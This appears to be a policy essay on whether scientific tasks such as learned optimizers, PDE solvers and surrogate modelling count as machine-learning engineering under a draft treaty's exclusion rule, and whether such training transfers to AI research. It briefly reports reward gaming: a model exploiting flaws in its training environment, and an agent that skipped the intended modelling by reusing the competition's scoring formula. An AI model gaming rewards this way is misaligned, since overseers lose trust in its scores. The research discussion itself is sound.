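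*PINNeval* (2026), an evaluation standard for physics-informed networks, includes the optimizer SOAP. *PINND* (2026) models electric charge in semiconductors. Its training needed two stages with Adam because the gradients conflicted, but SOAP could train all three networks together throughout. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a modified version, self-scaled SOAP, for high-precision work.

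*Beyond Adam* (2026) tests SOAP and another general optimizer, Muon, on interatomic potentials. Muon reshapes each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. It became known through nanoGPT speedruns, a kind of task that one AI company included in its list of wanted environments. For water, SOAP reduced the force error by 19% compared with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Muon alone did slightly worse than AdamW on forces and roughly doubled the energy error. On a second material, a combination of SOAP and Muon reduced force errors by 14%, or by 60% when the training data contained only energies.

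There seems to be no published case of SPRING or MinSR training a general-purpose model. Over a longer period, though, methods have also moved from scientific problems into general use. For example, Gauss published the idea behind Gauss–Newton in 1809, in a book about the orbits of planets and comets.

Tuning any of these optimizers for a scientific network is machine learning engineering under the activity definition. Under the object definition it usually isn't, unless the improvement also helps train models outside science. An agent that improves SPRING has probably helped only physicists, but one that finds a better version of SOAP for interatomic potentials may also have found a better way to train language models.

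### An optimizer with trainable values

A person designed every optimizer described so far and perhaps tuned a few settings. A learned optimizer replaces the fixed rule with a function U that has trainable values φ:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − U_φ(g_t, …)

Here θ_t holds the values being optimized at step t, such as a network's weights, and g_t is their gradient. U is often a small neural network that also receives averages of past gradients. In one common design, U returns a direction d and a magnitude m for each weight, and the update is 0.001 · d · e^(0.001m). The same U is applied to every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

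Two loops set φ. The inner loop uses the current rule to work on a problem for N steps. The outer loop measures how well that went across many problems and adjusts φ:

F(φ) = average over problems of [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θ_N)]

φ ← φ − β∇F(φ)

where β is the outer loop's own step size.

The smallest possible case has a single trainable value and a single inner step. Let the problems be the losses ½ax² with a = 1 and a = 4, both starting at x = 1, and let φ be the step size of gradient descent. The gradient at the start is a, so one step leads to x = 1 − φa. The average loss afterwards is

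F(φ) = ½[½(1 − φ)² + 2(1 − 4φ)²]

and its derivative is ½(65φ − 17). If the outer loop starts at φ = 0 with β = 0.02, its first three updates give 0.17, 0.23 and 0.25. It settles at 17/65, or about 0.26, where the derivative is zero. The average loss after one inner step is then 0.14, down from 1.25 at the start.

On a new problem with a = 10, the same rule moves x from 1 to about −1.6 and raises the loss from 5 to about 13. A second step raises it to 34. The training worked correctly, but the outer loop tuned the rule on problems that were all less steep than this one.

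In practice, the outer loop tunes thousands of parameters through thousands of inner steps, and gradients often explode over that many steps. Many teams therefore use evolution strategies. They add a small random change to φ in one run, subtract it in another, and move φ towards the version that did better. Averaged over many random changes, this gives a usable estimate of the gradient without working backwards through the inner loop.

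### Learn2Hop and VeLO

In 2021, Merchant and colleagues at Google adapted this technique to atomic structures in Learn2Hop. The inner loop moves atoms for 50,000 steps, and the outer loop trains the optimizer to reach a low final energy. Each of the 1,000 outer updates used 80 random starting arrangements, so training took at least four billion inner steps. The optimizer's network is tiny, with two layers of 32 units. Its inputs include the gradient, the step number and a description of each atom's neighbours.

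In tests by Merchant and colleagues on 13 Lennard-Jones atoms, Adam and FIRE found the best structure from about 20 of 150 random starts, while the learned optimizer found it from about 140. It had learned to settle into one structure and then make a sudden large move to another. An optimizer trained on clusters of silver and gold also worked on palladium and platinum, where basin hopping needed about ten times as many steps to get comparable results. But they saw this transfer only between similar kinds of energy function, and left developing a single optimizer for all tasks to future work.

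A year later, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimizer, *VeLO*, on a much broader set of problems. Two of them, Luke Metz and Amil Merchant, had also worked on Learn2Hop. VeLO's training problems were neural networks of many kinds, including image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test problems, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

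An independent evaluation was much less favourable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO on a standard industry benchmark and found that it still had one critical setting that needed tuning for each problem. VeLO wasn't faster than competing optimizers and didn't reliably find better solutions.

### Cheaper general optimizers

Newer learned optimizers take far less compute to train. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained the optimizer in *Celo2* in 4.5 hours on one graphics chip, using four small networks that classify images of 8 × 8 pixels. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those networks, and did better than AdamW. The paper reports that VeLO failed to generalize beyond 600 million weights.

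Part of the solution is to scale every update to a standard size and let the user choose the step size. In the small worked example, this would keep the steep problem's large gradient from producing an oversized step. Celo2 also applies Muon's reshaping step to its updates, so some of its success comes from human design.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the training of the learned optimizer Celo2 in two ways. The outer loop often restarts from late points in earlier runs, where learned optimizers tend to fail, and the optimizer learns to imitate a hand-designed one before learning to outperform it. With less than seven chip-hours of training, their version beat well-tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion weights.

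Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, reduced the compute needed to train a learned optimizer to 0.87 chip-hours. Their optimizer lowered the final loss of a small language model by 0.4% compared with Adam at its default settings. But each training step took 2.3 times as long, so running Adam for longer would probably work better in practice.

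Hand-designed optimizers therefore remain the usual choice for large models, and 1.3 billion weights is small by current standards. But the gap between learned and hand-designed optimizers has narrowed considerably since VeLO, with an amount of compute that would fit easily into a training environment.

### What a learned optimizer can be used for

Of the three activities, training an optimizer has the strongest claim to be machine learning engineering, because the resulting optimizer may be used to train other networks. A general learned optimizer can be used to build the next language model or the next learned optimizer, whereas a relaxed molecule is a final result and a trained interatomic potential only predicts energies and forces. Because such an optimizer is a method for making general-purpose AI, it meets the object definition as well as the activity definition. If it reduced the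 necessary computing power enough, it would also be the kind of advance that Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts.

Celo2 also shows that the training problems can look harmless. The optimizer was trained on networks that classify tiny pictures of clothes and digits, but it worked on a language model. A rule that exempted tasks with small networks or trivial data would exempt the training of this optimizer.

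Building a learned optimizer also gives the agent practice unusually close to AI research. The agent has to run many training jobs inside another one, work out whether the inner or outer loop is failing, and judge whether an update rule will still work on a network it wasn't trained on.

Optimizers trained for science are a weaker candidate because they are narrow. Yasmin and Vilalta (2026), in *PDE-State Conditioning for Learned Optimization Using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained one on physics-informed networks for a single equation, which describes a shape moving at constant speed. Its average error was 18% lower than Adam's on that equation but 22% higher on Burgers' equation. They then gave it two extra inputs that describe how the equation's error is spread over space and time. The new version's error was 74% lower than Adam's on the original equation, 30% lower on a second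 one and 7% lower on Burgers' equation, though the last difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

If such an optimizer works poorly on a different equation, it is unlikely to be much use for a language model, and in some cases it couldn't run on one without changes. A language model has no equation residual to supply as an input, and its weights have no neighbouring atoms for Learn2Hop to measure. Both optimizers are therefore outside the object definition, but they still count under the activity definition because U is itself a neural network that the outer loop trains.

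The finished optimizer is narrow, but the work of building it isn't necessarily. Merchant and colleagues started from an optimizer for neural networks, added information about neighbouring atoms, and changed how the outer loop handled sudden jumps in energy. An agent with working code for Learn2Hop could reverse this by replacing the atoms with small networks and removing the inputs that describe neighbours. The agent would still have to make the result work on large models, which took researchers several more years, but much of the outer loop could stay the same.

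## When the agent chooses whether to use machine learning

Many scientific tasks specify a target but not a method. An agent can pass the flow task by training a network or by speeding up a conventional simulator, so an inspector can't tell from the task's description whether the agent will do machine learning engineering.

### The task, the tools or the trajectory

An inspector can classify a task by reading its instructions and data before any agent has tried it. This is quick, and it works when the instructions prescribe a method, as they did for the AgenticSciML problems that ruled out ordinary numerical integration. When the instructions leave the method open, the inspector has to predict what the agent will do, and the next model may choose a different method.

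The tools that the environment provides, meaning its software libraries, chips and data, give the inspector only weak evidence of whether an agent will use machine learning. An agent with 500 finished simulations and a graphics chip is more likely to train a network than one with neither. But an agent can use a machine learning library without training anything, as Claude did when it wrote its cosmology solver in JAX, and it can write a small network from scratch in any general programming language.

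The trajectory shows whether the agent used machine learning. It is available only after an attempt, but the developer can inspect it before updating the agent's weights. Attempts at the same task can differ. If three of eight attempts train networks and five write solvers, the rule has to specify whether the developer drops those three attempts or the whole task. Dropping only the three also changes what the agent learns from the other five, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group.

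### A learned generator and a conventional solver

An environment can itself contain machine learning. *GAV* (Generator–Agent–Verifier; Li and Mou, 2026) is an environment for agents that write programs to solve partial differential equations.

To score such a program, a verifier needs the right answers, and computing them with a detailed simulation is slow. GAV avoids this by choosing the answer first and then working backwards to a problem that has this answer, a technique known as the method of manufactured solutions. Heat in a rod gives a simple example. With a heat source f, the equation is

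∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x² = f

Suppose the chosen answer is u = e^(−t) sin x and κ = 3. Both derivatives equal −e^(−t) sin x, so the left side is −e^(−t) sin x + 3e^(−t) sin x, and f must be 2e^(−t) sin x. The agent receives f, κ, the starting temperature sin x and the temperatures at the ends of the rod, and has to find u. The verifier already has the exact u without running a simulation.

An arbitrary formula would rarely look like a real flow, so Li and Mou trained a neural network to propose realistic answers. They simulated 100,000 flows in a square containing two fixed obstacles and used 80,000 of them for training. The network turns random noise into a new flow, described by smooth functions with exact derivatives. Putting its velocity u and pressure p into the Navier–Stokes equations gives the force that would produce this flow:

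f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

where ν is the fluid's viscosity. A second network learns which problems the current program gets wrong and steers the generator towards similar ones.

For the main flow experiment, Li and Mou used two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One mainly explored new approaches and the other mainly refined the current program. They had five rounds of up to four hours each, with four GPUs. They could request new problems, look up the force at any point and time, and use the verifier to check a program's error and running time. Their instructions gave them "full freedom to choose methods". The starting program assumed that the velocity never changes.

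The final program's average error on 32 test problems was 0.10%, compared with 0.35%, 1.64% and 1.90% for three established simulation packages, FEniCSx, COMSOL and Nektar++. On 96 further problems that Li and Mou built without the generator, the program's error was 0.13%, so its accuracy wasn't limited to the generator's problems. But the agents had spent up to 40 hours fitting their program to one arrangement of obstacles, whereas the packages are general-purpose, so the result doesn't show that the agents wrote a better solver for fluids in general.

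The appendices describe how the agents reached this result. In the second round, they combined two conventional solvers, one on a grid of 1,008 × 1,008 cells and the other on 1,056 × 1,056, because each grid represented the obstacles' slanted edges slightly differently. In the third, they found that they could reconstruct how the force changed over time from 25 snapshots instead of the program's 61, and they used the saved computation for smaller time steps. In the fourth, they switched one of the two solvers to a more accurate time-stepping formula. The fifth round brought no improvement.

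Li and Mou also ran six experiments on charged particles and one on measured water flow. The programs in the three particle experiments traced in the appendices were also conventional, even though the particle tasks required only summary quantities such as density and heat flux, for which a scientist might well train a surrogate.

In GAV, the machine learning is in the environment, and the agents whose work the appendices describe did numerical analysis. This matters because reinforcement learning changes the probability of the agent's own words and commands, and the agent didn't write the generator's code. Li and Mou used GAV to develop programs and didn't change the models' weights, but a developer could train an agent in the same setup. That agent would mostly learn about grids and time steps. If a developer instead asked an agent to build the generator, the agent would be doing machine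 learning engineering under the activity definition.

An inspector who searched environments for neural networks would therefore wrongly flag GAV and miss the flow task, whose environment contains only finished simulations and a scoring program.

The generator did affect the agents' results. When Li and Mou replaced it with random smooth flows that hadn't been fitted to any data, the error after three rounds was 3.3 times as high. The agents also practised a habit that machine learning engineers need, which is checking changes on fresh problems. In the fifth round, one agent changed how much weight each grid's prediction received. This reduced the error on a few development problems but not on the fresh ones used to select programs, so the old version stayed. An engineer who overfits a network by tuning it on too little data detects the mistake in the same way.

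### Agents that write conventional solvers

Some systems fix in advance whether the agent uses machine learning. According to the survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), ADSL-PDE has a language model adjust the design of a neural solver within a fixed set of options. Three other projects have language models write conventional solvers.

In *SciML Agents*, Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should write code that uses established numerical methods, because networks trained to output solutions directly are often inaccurate. Their benchmark has 1,000 word problems about quantities that change over time, such as the charge on a discharging capacitor. The model has to work out the equation and call a standard solver from the Python library SciPy. The instructions name the solver function, so the model's main numerical choice is between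 explicit methods and the implicit methods that stiff equations need.

A separate set of trick questions tests that choice. The equations look stiff but aren't, because large terms cancel. For example, 5,000(sin²t + cos²t − 1) is always zero. GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 22% of the trigonometric questions with a basic prompt, and on all of them with an added instruction to simplify first.

Gaonkar and colleagues also trained several small models to imitate worked solutions to 900 of the benchmark's problems. After training, 97% of the programs written by the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, ran, up from 27%, and accuracy among those that ran rose from 63% to 88%. Multiplying these rates shows that the model went from solving about 17% of the test problems to about 85%. Training on solver tasks can therefore make a weak model much better at them. The team didn't test whether the training also changed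 the model's skill at machine learning. Larger recent models did nearly perfectly without extra training.

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) covers partial differential equations and lets the model choose the method. The model receives a description of the equation and an empty Python function to fill in. The function takes starting conditions and times, but no solved examples that a program could learn from. A comment in the function suggests using JAX or PyTorch, a similar library, but only to make the program run faster.

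In CodePDE, sixteen language models wrote programs to solve five equations. On average, 41% of their programs ran at the first attempt and 84% ran after up to four rounds of debugging. The models then refined the most accurate programs. For Burgers' equation, most models tended to use simple finite differences and Euler's method, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to use more sophisticated schemes. Li and Mou later reran CodePDE on their own flow problems with a newer model. The error on 96 separate test problems was 3.1% with a fixed set of practice problems and 0.19% when the model could request new ones from GAV.

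*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) is stricter. Its 645 problems cover 11 families of equations, and the agent has to use one of three professional simulation libraries. A program passes if it runs, has at most about ten times the error of a baseline solver, and takes at most three times as long. The time limit would leave little room for training a network during the run, although the rules don't forbid it.

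Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on a single attempt, passing 54% of the problems in the main library, DOLFINx, but only 32% in deal.II, which uses C++. GPT-5.4 improved from 46% to 60% in DOLFINx when it could submit up to three programs and see what had gone wrong with the earlier ones. Weaker models mostly failed because their code didn't run. Stronger models also failed many problems because their programs were inaccurate or slow, so reinforcement learning would teach them more numerical analysis. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

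### How often the conventional program wins

CodePDE allows a direct comparison because neural networks had already been tested on the same equations. The table gives the lowest average relative error for each approach. The first column of results covers the 12 language models in the paper's main comparison, after refinement.

| Equation | Solver written by a language model | Solver written by a person | Learned model |
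|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (a shape moving at constant speed) | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.22% |
| Burgers' equation | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.78% |
| Seepage through rock | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.98% |
| Reaction–diffusion (chemicals that react as they spread) | 1.7% | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| Compressible gas flow | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.45% |

The language models' solvers beat the best learned model on three equations and lost on two. This comparison somewhat favors the language models, since each of their results comes from the best of many programs. It also leaves out speed, the usual reason for training a surrogate.

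The two losses have different causes. In the reaction–diffusion problem, part of the equation has an exact solution. The human-written solver used it, while the language models approximated that part numerically. A better grasp of the mathematics would have closed most of the gap without a network. For gas flow, a large pretrained model was about four times as accurate as even the human-written solver.

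A conventional program's win on an engineering benchmark was more surprising. Safran, a French aerospace company, created the benchmark, PLAID, to compare surrogates. In one of its problems, Tensile2D, entrants predict the displacements and stresses in a square plate with semicircular notches as it deforms under load. They get 500 solved examples and five numbers describing each material, but not the equation that relates stress to strain. Safran withheld the equation so that nobody could rebuild the simulator.

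PhysicsX's *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark* (2026) describes how agents rebuilt the simulator behind the PLAID benchmark's data. PhysicsX develops surrogates for engineers, and its neural network had led the leaderboard for nine months. One of the company's researchers asked an agent whether it could reverse engineer the simulator from the data. The agent's first attempt, written in Python, was already more accurate than the best surrogate on the benchmark.

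The agent then brought in stronger models to propose equations for how the material hardens, fit the unknown constants to the examples and test the result on held-out examples. When a constant came out as 1.0535, the agents took the odd value as a sign that the equation had the wrong form. They eventually reached errors of around 10⁻⁸, and their score on the public leaderboard was zero to the displayed precision. Each simulation took about 0.4 seconds, so a surrogate would have saved little time either.

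The account comes only from the company, and no outside group appears to have reproduced the work. The researcher suggested the approach, so the case shows that an agent can rebuild a simulator but not that it would choose to. PhysicsX expects that more capable agents may do so unprompted, and notes that this problem was relatively simple.

The winning agents on Tensile2D worked on solid mechanics, although the task belongs to a machine learning benchmark and supplies 500 labelled examples, as the flow task does. An inspector who read only the task would be misled about what they did. The agents did fit constants to data, but each constant had a physical meaning, like the k that a chemist adjusts in the decay example. If the activity definition draws the line at neural networks, it doesn't cover this work.

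### A search across six scientific problems

The broadest evidence on which methods win comes from Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in 2026. The Google team's system, ERA, looks for the program that scores highest on a scientific problem. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in most experiments, rewrites an existing program, the system runs and scores the new version, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. To decide which program u to rewrite next, ERA picks the one with the highest value of

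rank(u) + (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u))

Here rank(u) is higher for better-scoring programs, n is the number of programs so far, V(u) is the number of times the search has visited u or its descendants, and N is the total number of visits. The second term favours programs that the search has rarely visited, so the search can return to an old idea when the current one stops improving.

Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 Kaggle competitions and then applied it to six scientific problems.

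| Problem | Leading program | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| Combining gene activity data from different laboratories | Two existing statistical methods, ComBat and BBKNN, used together | No |
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | An epidemic model combined with historical averages | No |
| Forecasting time series of many kinds | Mostly boosted decision trees and combinations of simpler models | None reported |
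| Labelling land use in satellite images | U-Net++, SegFormer and U-Net | Yes |
| Predicting activity in a zebrafish brain | Two custom networks, one of them for the next time step only | Yes |
| Computing difficult integrals | A standard integration routine plus a 'series acceleration' formula | No |

Neural networks performed best in two of the six. Boosted decision trees are also machine learning, so a count that wasn't limited to neural networks would also include the time series problem and some of the COVID-19 forecasts that beat the official one.

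The networks did best where no usable equation is known. No known formula identifies land use from pixel colours, or predicts the activity of 71,721 neurons from their last four measurements. For the integrals, the mathematics was available and the program only had to apply it well. It got 17 of 19 unseen integrals right to within 3%, though the standard routine had failed on all of them. CodePDE's results and the PLAID case mostly fit this pattern, since both involve physical laws that a program can state exactly. The pattern is only rough, because simple statistics did best on the COVID-19 and gene activity problems, which have no exact law either.

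ERA wasn't always free to choose whether to use machine learning. For the satellite images, the instructions required it to train a model. For the gene activity data, many searches started from a summary of a particular published method. The search without such a summary produced a method close to ComBat, which corrects, without a neural network, for differences between laboratories.

Two of the team's experiments are relevant to whether an inspector can rely on the list of tools. In the time-series experiment, ERA mostly produced boosted trees when it could use standard machine learning libraries. When the team then limited it to basic libraries for arithmetic, data tables and holiday dates, it wrote a forecaster that subtracts the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effect of holidays in turn, and the result was still competitive. But in the Kaggle competitions, ERA wrote its own boosted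 trees without the usual packages when the team told it to. Removing a library therefore makes machine learning less convenient, but a capable agent can still write the code it needs.

The winning program also may not show all the work that led to it. ERA's best method for the gene activity data contains no network, but in other searches on the same problem ERA built and trained several, including versions of the published networks scVI and TabVI. Suppose an agent trained three such networks in a single attempt, discarded them and then submitted the statistical method. Someone who saw only the submitted program would find no machine learning, but if the attempt scored well, standard GRPO would also reinforce the way the agent had trained the discarded networks.

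## Does a scientific purpose change what the agent learns?

An agent that trains a network on the way to a scientific result may get better at training networks, whatever the result is for. That is the basis of an argument for applying the exclusion rule to tasks with embedded machine learning, meaning tasks that use machine learning as one step towards a scientific result:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that earned the score.
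2. In these tasks, those actions include building and debugging models.
3. Skill at building and debugging models carries over to work on general-purpose AI.
4. The exclusion rule exists to withhold that skill.
5. Therefore, a task's scientific purpose is irrelevant to whether the rule should cover it.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. But whether the first two are true depends on the agent and on how the verifier awards the score, and researchers have tested the claim about carry-over only indirectly.

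### How much of the score depends on machine learning

Suppose that an attempt at the flow task succeeds only if the agent both trains the network well, which happens with probability p, and handles the water at the channel walls correctly, which happens with probability q. If the two are independent, the success rate is pq. Let training control each probability through its own adjustable value, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). The success rate then rises with a at the rate p(1 − p)q and with b at the rate q(1 − q)p. Dividing the first rate by the second compares how strongly training improves each skill:

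machine learning : physics = (1 − p) : (1 − q)

The agent therefore learns more about whichever part it fails at more often. If it trains the network well in 20% of attempts and gets the walls right in 90%, the push towards better network training is eight times as strong as the push towards better physics. Swapping the percentages reverses the ratio. GRPO's rescaling of the scores doesn't change this. A real agent doesn't store its skills in separate values, but the calculation shows why machine learning has no fixed share of a task's score.

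The person who writes the verifier can also shift the balance. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandMLE, a set of training environments with a maximum reward of 1. The agent earns up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for producing a valid file of predictions. The remaining 0.6 depends on the predictions' accuracy, so a weak agent can raise its score considerably without training a better model.

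Other verifiers reward the machine learning steps directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used a separate, fixed model to insert print statements into the agent's programs to show how far each one got. A program that failed completely received −10, and one that got further received 0.1 more for each milestone it reached, such as loading the data, building a model or training it. They chose this design partly because an agent might otherwise skip machine learning. In a Kaggle machine learning competition about finding the phrase that conveys a tweet's mood, the agent settled on a program that compared phrases using the competition's scoring formula and trained no model.

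Running time also affects what the agent learns. Many developers train agents asynchronously, updating the model as attempts finish. In a fixed period, an action that takes ten minutes can contribute twelve times as many updates as an equally likely action that takes two hours. In a flow task where both methods work, this would favour a quickly trained network over a slow simulator. Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by weighting each update by the action's duration. Without the correction, their agent settled on a simple text classifier that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored slightly higher.

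Some newer methods also assign credit more precisely than standard GRPO. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each experiment as soon as it finishes. An experiment earns −1 if the agent's code causes an error and at least 1.8 if the predictions would win a gold medal, with a small bonus for improving on the previous result. The reward applies only to the actions taken since the previous experiment. With this method, an agent that fixed an unstable training run in the flow task would get credit for the fix even if it later made a mistake in the physics.

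There is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on a scientific task can make an agent better at the machine learning in it. One of the 12 Kaggle tasks that Yang and colleagues used is to predict the properties of transparent conductors, materials that let light through and carry electricity. Before training, a small model with three billion weights reached an average error of 0.178. After training, the best of 128 programs it wrote had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.083 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Across all 12 tasks, the small model did 22% better than Claude on average. But the team trained a separate copy for each task and tested it on the same task, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

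### One skill or many

Whether the skill carries over depends partly on whether machine learning research is one general skill or many narrow ones. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected AI systems to get better at programming first and then become capable of research on their own. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that is very good at coding would need little further work to be very good at AI research. The interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so the sample may lean towards people who take that idea seriously.

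Sceptics think AI models get good at a job mainly by training on that job, and that "machine learning research" covers many different jobs. They compare the plan to spending years on the general skill of learning chess and expecting to become a grandmaster after an hour at the board.

One reply is that a few narrow skills may be enough. A system that could build training environments and fix failed training runs could help train its successors in everything else. Setting a problem often takes less expertise than solving it, so the system could keep writing exercises slightly beyond its own ability. Sceptics answer that someone who doesn't know a field can't tell which exercises are worth setting, unless the field has a simple measure of success. Each new skill would also need its own training, so computing power would limit the pace.

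Debugging gives evidence for both answers. Some debugging skills are much the same for every network, such as noticing that the loss has become unstable, choosing a learning rate schedule and avoiding known traps in the software. The flow task gives an agent practice in all of these. Other problems depend on what the network is for. A language model may learn to score well by exploiting a flaw in its training environment, and an engineer can recognise this only by knowing what good work in that environment looks like. A network that predicts water flow offers little practice at recognising such problems. OpenAI's own agents were far better at checking training runs than at writing inference code, which also suggests that these skills are separate.

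Either view would weaken the argument if taken to its extreme. If programming skill is nearly all that AI research requires, scientific tasks would teach it, but so would repairing a web server, and an exclusion rule limited to machine learning would withhold very little. If every skill is narrow, an agent that tunes flow networks learns little else. The argument is strongest if most machine learning projects share skills that ordinary programming doesn't use. The general part of debugging is a good candidate, but only experiments can show how much it contributes.

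### Training on some machine learning tasks, testing on others

Liu, Chai and colleagues (*ML-Agent*, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on nine machine learning tasks and tested it on ten new ones from MLE-bench. The model first imitated 10,000 attempts by agents running GPT-4o mini, then practised single steps by reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, its solutions to the new tasks were hardly better than the starter programs provided. Reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks raised the average improvement over those programs to about 3%, 6% and 16% respectively.

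This suggests that variety matters, but gains on the training tasks didn't always carry over to new ones. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary chat model, its solutions beat the starter programs by 13% on the training tasks but were 12% worse on the new ones. The trained agent's lead over DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger, also varied a lot by task. The agent scored 0.20 against 0.16 at identifying individual whales, but 0.9753 against 0.9752 at detecting toxic comments.

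Some of the improvement had little to do with machine learning. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time. On a photo classification task, dropping the penalty for invalid commands and errors did the most harm, cutting accuracy from 68.9% to 57.1%. Learning to operate the environment was evidently a large part of learning the task.

The same doubt applies to *ML-AutoResearch*, which uses a much larger set of tasks. Its pipeline used GPT-5 to generate machine learning projects around real datasets, and 555 of the projects passed an automatic check. Models then learned by imitating 17,000 successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. Average scores on MLGym rose by 5.7% for the model with four billion weights, 9.1% for the one with eight billion and 5.9% for the one with 14 billion.

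The generated tasks use MLGym's own format, so the models may partly have learned the format. Before training, they often failed because they repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of attempts, and avoiding that is a general agent skill. However, the gains weren't limited to MLGym. On MLAgentBench, which has different code and scoring, the largest model's average rose from 0.13 to 0.42 out of 1, although results varied widely between runs. The trained models also did about 5% better at tuning a small language model. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because no training task shared eight consecutive words with a test task, and only six of the 555 training tasks were at least moderately similar to one.

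A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. *CoTrace* (2026) tested this with models trained on computer terminal work, which then had to fix bugs in real software. In a minimal harness, a model trained by imitation solved 24.7% of the problems, while the original model solved 34.7%. In another harness, the same trained model solved 35.0%. An evaluator who used only the minimal harness would have concluded that the training made the model much worse.

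MLExpert is a better test of whether gains come from familiarity with the format. Du and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion weights, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In their own harness, the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal rose from 37.9% to 72.7% on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions. In Claude Code, a general-purpose harness made by Anthropic, it rose from 42.4% to 69.7%. The gain was about a fifth smaller in Claude Code, which suggests that most of the improvement came from skill rather than familiarity with the format.

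MLExpert also comes closest to testing scientific tasks directly. Its imitation stage mixed Kaggle competitions with tasks based on papers in *Nature* and related journals, and the team removed any tasks that overlapped with the tests. The trained model got better at ten scientific tasks, at designing algorithms, and at improving the software around an AI agent, which is work on general-purpose AI. Because the training combined both kinds of task, it's unclear how much the scientific ones contributed to these gains.

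### Transfer between less similar tasks

Transfer can be uneven in tasks outside machine learning. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were a shopping website, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the larger of their two models by an average of 41 percentage points in the training environment, but by only 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 points in the training environment and 3.3 in the others.

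Individual results differ widely from the averages. After training on search questions, the larger model's score on the shopping site rose from 28.6 to 47.1, because it had learned to write short, specific queries instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training on the shopping site raised its search score by only 2.1 points. So even if training on general machine learning helps with science, the benefit may be smaller in the other direction.

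Training in one environment can also hurt performance in another. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the larger model came to rely on the list. Its score on the shopping site, which has no such list, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual tasks, similarly found that broad training sets helped on other tasks while narrow ones could hurt, because a model may learn a default strategy that is wrong elsewhere.

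Similar structure seems to help transfer between tasks more than a similar topic does. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compared six kinds of negotiation, and the two largest transfer gains were between the two environments where agents haggle over a price. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 environments, argues that transfer depends on the abilities tasks require, whatever their field. This supports the view that a scientific label is irrelevant to what the agent learns. The flow task and a language model project have different subjects, but in both an agent writes a training loop, watches a loss and compares runs.

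The same finding makes it hard to justify separating machine learning from other tasks, because quite different tasks can also share structure. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports the improvement described in its title and suggests that shared structural demands may explain it. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a game in which it had to work out what four unlabelled controls did and remember this for later rounds. The model also improved at an unrelated alchemy game and at simulated computer-terminal tasks, although the team isn't sure what caused the improvement on the terminal tasks.

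Reinforcement learning may strengthen features inside a model that are useful across different kinds of problems. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified internal features that seemed to account for a trained model's success on new problems. The researchers then tested these features on logic and everyday physics questions they hadn't used to find them. Switching the features off made the trained model worse at these questions, and amplifying them in the original model made it better. These were single questions rather than long tasks, so the result may not apply to agents that train networks.

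### Small networks and large ones

Another objection is that an agent learns little about training large models from small scientific networks. The flow network fits on one chip, so the agent can't use it to practise running a large cluster or choosing settings that can't be tested at full size.

SandMLE gives a partial answer. Real competitions are slow to train on because their datasets are large, so Zhou and colleagues had language models generate 848 small competitions from 60 real ones. Each has 50 to 200 examples that follow a rule set by the generating program. In one task, the sharpness of edges in an artificial road image determines how severe the damage is. The average time to run an agent's program fell from 196 seconds to 14, which made reinforcement learning on whole attempts practical.

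The skills carried over to real competitions. The largest of three models raised its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 13.6% to 27.3%, but with only 22 competitions, that is three extra medals. The smallest model gained two medals and the middle one gained one. The gains also depended on the harness. The largest model's medal rate didn't change in one alternative harness and rose from 18.2% to 27.3% in another.

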